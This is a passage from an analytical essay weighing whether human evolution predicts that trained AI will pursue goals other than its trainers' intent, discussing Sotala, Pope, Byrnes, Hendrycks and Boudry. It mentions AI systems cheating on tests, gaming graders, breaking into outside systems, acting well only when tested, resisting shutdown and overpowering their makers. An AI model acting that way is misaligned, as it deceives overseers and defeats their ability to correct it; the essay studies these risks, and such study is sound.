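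This only partly undermines the first premise. Selection does apply one criterion, how well a gene does relative to its rivals, but it doesn't push a population towards any fixed result. A trainer who scores an AI against a fixed standard gives it a steadier target than our ancestors had.

In 2023 Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI safety, argued that selection favours particular traits, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. In England, selection favoured light peppered moths until factory soot blackened their surroundings, then dark ones, then light ones again once the air cleared. A breeder who wanted light moths would say she was selecting for lightness, and the moths' fitness would only measure how strictly she did it. Similarly, selection gave people a desire for children, and most still have it. Sotala concluded that the human case is, if anything, weak evidence that an AI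 consistently rewarded for one thing will go on wanting it.

His critics replied that both colours spread because they hid moths from birds, so survival and reproduction explain the whole history better than a list of colours does. One commenter added that selection can keep favouring a conditional rule, such as "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm", as the climate changes. In principle, somebody could write out inclusive fitness as one very large rule of this kind, but no brain contains that rule because it is too complicated. Limits on complexity apply to AI as well. Training tends to find something simple that fits the examples, whether or not it is what the trainer intended.

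Sotala accepted the weak conclusion and said he objected only to the strong one. The argument then turned to whether old desires can produce radically new behaviour. A critic pointed out that curiosity and the fear of death dictate few specific actions. For most of history nobody tried to wipe out a disease, but people with the same fears later eradicated smallpox. Sotala answered that an ancient listener would have understood the motive. That is probably true, but a developer who knew exactly what her AI wanted could still fail to foresee what it would do once it had new means.

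*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an online essay, argues that the 2025 book makes a different mistake by treating the "goal" of genes as making as many copies as possible of a molecule. If selection worked that way, animals would fill their cells with spare DNA, which would require almost no resources. They don't, because selection acts on inherited traits, whatever they are made of. People who want grandchildren who take after them therefore want something fairly close to what selection favours. The two are still not identical, since men would otherwise pay large sums to donate sperm.

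### Is training an AI like evolution?

Pope (2023) disputes the fourth premise in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but almost everything it learned is lost when the animal dies. Selection then slightly changes the mix of genes in the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, there are about 1.2 billion steps of learning for each step of selection. Once humans could teach their children, some of that learning began to accumulate. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of it survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

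In his view, this explains why human abilities took off. People had found a way to stop losing nearly everything they learned, and their brains had not suddenly improved. AI companies put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas evolution spread the equivalent over millions of short-lived brains. The companies therefore don't waste learning on this scale and can't make a comparable gain by preserving it.

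Pope also rejects the usual description of humans as trained in one environment and then released into another. A person born in 1990 learned what to want in a world that already had condoms and ice cream. In machine-learning terms, an ancient hunter and a modern office worker are two separate training runs. In the CoinRun experiment, by contrast, researchers trained an agent, moved the coin and tested the same agent. If they had trained a new network on the new levels, few people would have been alarmed that the two networks behaved differently.

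*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution had a much harder task than AI developers do. A genome has to specify a body and a brain that will develop in unpredictable surroundings, whereas AI training adjusts the finished network directly. Possibly no genome could ensure that every adult wants something as abstract as inclusive fitness. Developers would be in evolution's position if they could choose only a network's architecture and training settings, and nobody tries to give an AI its goals that way.

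Pope's point about speed seems right, and it removes most of the support human history gave to the idea of a sudden leap. His point about goals is less decisive. It shows that humans had an extra way to end up with the wrong goals, because their genes shaped their brains only indirectly. But an AI's trainers also see only its behaviour, so a network can still score well for the wrong reason.

The most careful answer to Pope comes from someone who agrees with much of what he says. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, accepts that learning within a lifetime is closer to AI training than evolution is. He compares the genome to the code that programmers write, and the adult mind to the trained network. He then replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who is clever but can't foresee everything:

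| Ev's humans | AI |
|---|---|
| Ev designs the brain's learning rules and inborn drives | Programmers write the training code and reward function |
| A person learns over a lifetime | Developers train a network |
| An adult acts on what he or she has learned to want | A trained AI acts, and may go on learning |
| Ev leaves people alone for 100,000 years | People let AI work without close supervision |

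Imagine a designer, Ev, who stands in for evolution and wants her humans to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a dislike of pain, a taste for sugar and an interest in new places, and tests them in Africa, where they do well. When she returns in 2025, she finds them drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. They still have all the drives she designed, but she would not have predicted much of what they do.

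The lifetime comparison doesn't suggest that a trained mind must crave its reward signal. Byrnes points out that most people don't want to take cocaine, even though it acts directly on the brain's reward system. Over many generations, though, people have invented more and more things that satisfy their drives without the benefits that satisfying those drives used to bring.

Byrnes also disputes that the human take-off was a one-time gain from learning that had previously been wasted. People produce ideas, pick out the good ones and build on them, and every round gives them new options. He expects that Ev would be even more surprised if she came back after another 100,000 years. An AI that could do this in any field would keep creating situations that its training never covered. In early 2025 he thought that no publicly available model could do so to any significant degree. AI has since become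 very good at mathematics, but Lean can check proofs in that field. Byrnes was more concerned with fields such as business and moral philosophy, where an AI has no comparable way to find out that it is wrong.

A reader objected that Ev gave her humans only a few crude drives, whereas a language model learns from millions of accounts of what people feel, want and consider fair. The difference is real, but Soares had already warned against being reassured by a model's good answers to moral questions, since an AI can know what people want without wanting it too.

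Pope saw two ways AI could still advance very fast: by doing AI research and by gathering its own training data. AI agents now do a good deal of AI research. He expected neither to cause as abrupt a jump as human culture did, and thought developers could study both in advance. He reviewed eight safety techniques and eleven recent technical advances, and predicted that ordinary engineering would fix most conflicts between them. He considered self-gathered data riskier because a model's values depend more on its data than on details of its design. The experiments with self-evolving agents support that worry on a small scale. After learning from their own records of easy problems, agents lost a useful habit that their training had strengthened.

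### Is breeding a better comparison?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has used evolution to argue instead about which AIs will spread. AI systems meet the three standard conditions for natural selection: they vary, new versions inherit features from old ones, and some succeed in the market while others disappear. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he expects competition between companies and between armies to produce selfish and deceptive AIs.

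The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *Philosophical Studies*, and Boudry summarises their case in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). Dogs meet the same three conditions, yet most are friendly, because people decide which ones breed and seldom choose dogs that bite. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but breeders get the traits they select for. By this standard AI is still domesticated, because people decide which models to build and release, and companies hurry to fix a chatbot that threatens or insults its users.

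Competition can also favour safety. Flying has become much safer because airlines compete for passengers who care a lot about crashes. Boudry thinks even hostile governments would have no use for an AI that disobeys its own programmers.

This is a good answer to the claim that competition must breed selfishness, but it is less reassuring about proxies. A breeder can control every mating and still get an animal she doesn't want. Egg companies didn't want hens that killed each other in shared cages, just as governments don't want disobedient AI, but the companies bred such hens anyway. Customers also can't easily tell whether an AI behaves well only because it expects a test, whereas a plane crash is obvious.

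People who breed AI systems can also delegate the selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine selected parent agents by a rule that used test scores, and no person judged the character of each new agent. Such a system is neither wild nor domesticated in the way a sheepdog is. Boudry and Friederich agree that letting very intelligent AIs fight for survival in truly Darwinian conditions would be dangerous, though Boudry saw no sign in 2025 that this was about to happen. Friederich, who had been the more worried of the two, became less afraid that evolution would make AI selfish but remained concerned about other dangers.

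Boudry notes that thousands of years of breeding haven't stopped dogs from biting or made cattle accept slaughter calmly. Dogs and cattle inherited the drives behind this behavior from wild ancestors, which an AI doesn't have, so the difficulty of removing them may not carry over to AI. If an AI resists being switched off, the cause must lie in its training, in the human writing it learned from, or in its own reasoning about its goals.

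### Has direct evidence made the analogy obsolete?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that comparing AI training to evolution is no longer useful. Someone guessing how many casualties the next war will cause could reasonably start from the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million. It would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war in Ukraine that way, because even poor reports from the front are better evidence. The essay accepts that evolution may have deserved a place in a best guess about AI in 2005, but researchers can now train a model and watch what it does in unfamiliar conditions.

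Several readers broadly agreed, but one replied that the underlying argument had never depended on evolution. If you train a complicated system until it scores well, you can't tell from the score how it works, so you can't confidently predict its behaviour elsewhere without studying it further. On this view, evolution is one piece of evidence for a general point. Hubinger and colleagues' definitions lead to the same point, and experiments with CoinRun agents demonstrated it in real networks.

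The weak conclusion is therefore safe to draw even if the analogy is poor. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also accepts it, but argues that evolution can't support a stronger conclusion.

The comparison with Ukraine is less convincing against the strong conclusion, which concerns AIs far more capable than any that exist. Predicting what they will do is more like forecasting the next war than counting casualties in Ukraine. But a forecaster would still learn more from recent wars than from ancient ones, and today's models are the closest equivalent to recent wars that AI researchers have.

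Yudkowsky would answer that some problems appear only at dangerous levels of ability. An AI can't seriously consider overpowering its makers until it has a real chance of succeeding. Soares likewise expects that people have already seen most of the warning signs, and calls it inconvenient that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late. They could be right, but if good behaviour from today's models is such weak evidence, the argument depends heavily on human evolution, which is a single case. One case can show that a mind shaped by selection may want something other than what selection favoured, but not how often this happens or how much harm usually follows.

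Evolution is also no longer "the only case we know about", as Yudkowsky described it in 2022. Training has since produced AI systems that do mathematics, write software and carry out research. Some cheat on tests or follow whatever they think a grader rewards, and some have broken into outside systems, but they also do much of what people ask. Their behavior so far fits goals that are partly right and sometimes badly wrong. It doesn't support easy confidence in training or the view that trained goals break completely with the trainers' aim, and it can't yet rule out a worse break in more capable systems.

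Some researchers expect good goals to carry over further than abilities. Byrnes summarises an argument he attributes to Beren Millidge and Pope, that it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one, so an AI that had adopted people's preferences could apply them to things nobody has yet invented. Byrnes doubts that such preferences would survive every new idea the AI had about itself and the world, and he leans towards pessimism.

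Human evolution can't settle this disagreement. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection couldn't favour those who wanted it. Soares acknowledges that apes couldn't reason about fitness, but he treats humans' later failure to pursue it as typical of what to expect from AI. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a lot of text about honesty, kindness and what people want before anyone rewards it, so its trainers can reward behaviour that comes from concepts it already has. But that text also covers tests, graders and rewards, and training could strengthen the model's interest in those instead.

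Natural selection had no overseer to intervene when people began to use contraception. Developers can inspect a model, retrain it or refuse to release it, and Soares grants that this foresight gives them a better chance than evolution had. The strong conclusion therefore also requires that developers miss the problem or fail to correct it in time. Evidence about whether they will has to come from AI systems and the companies that build them.
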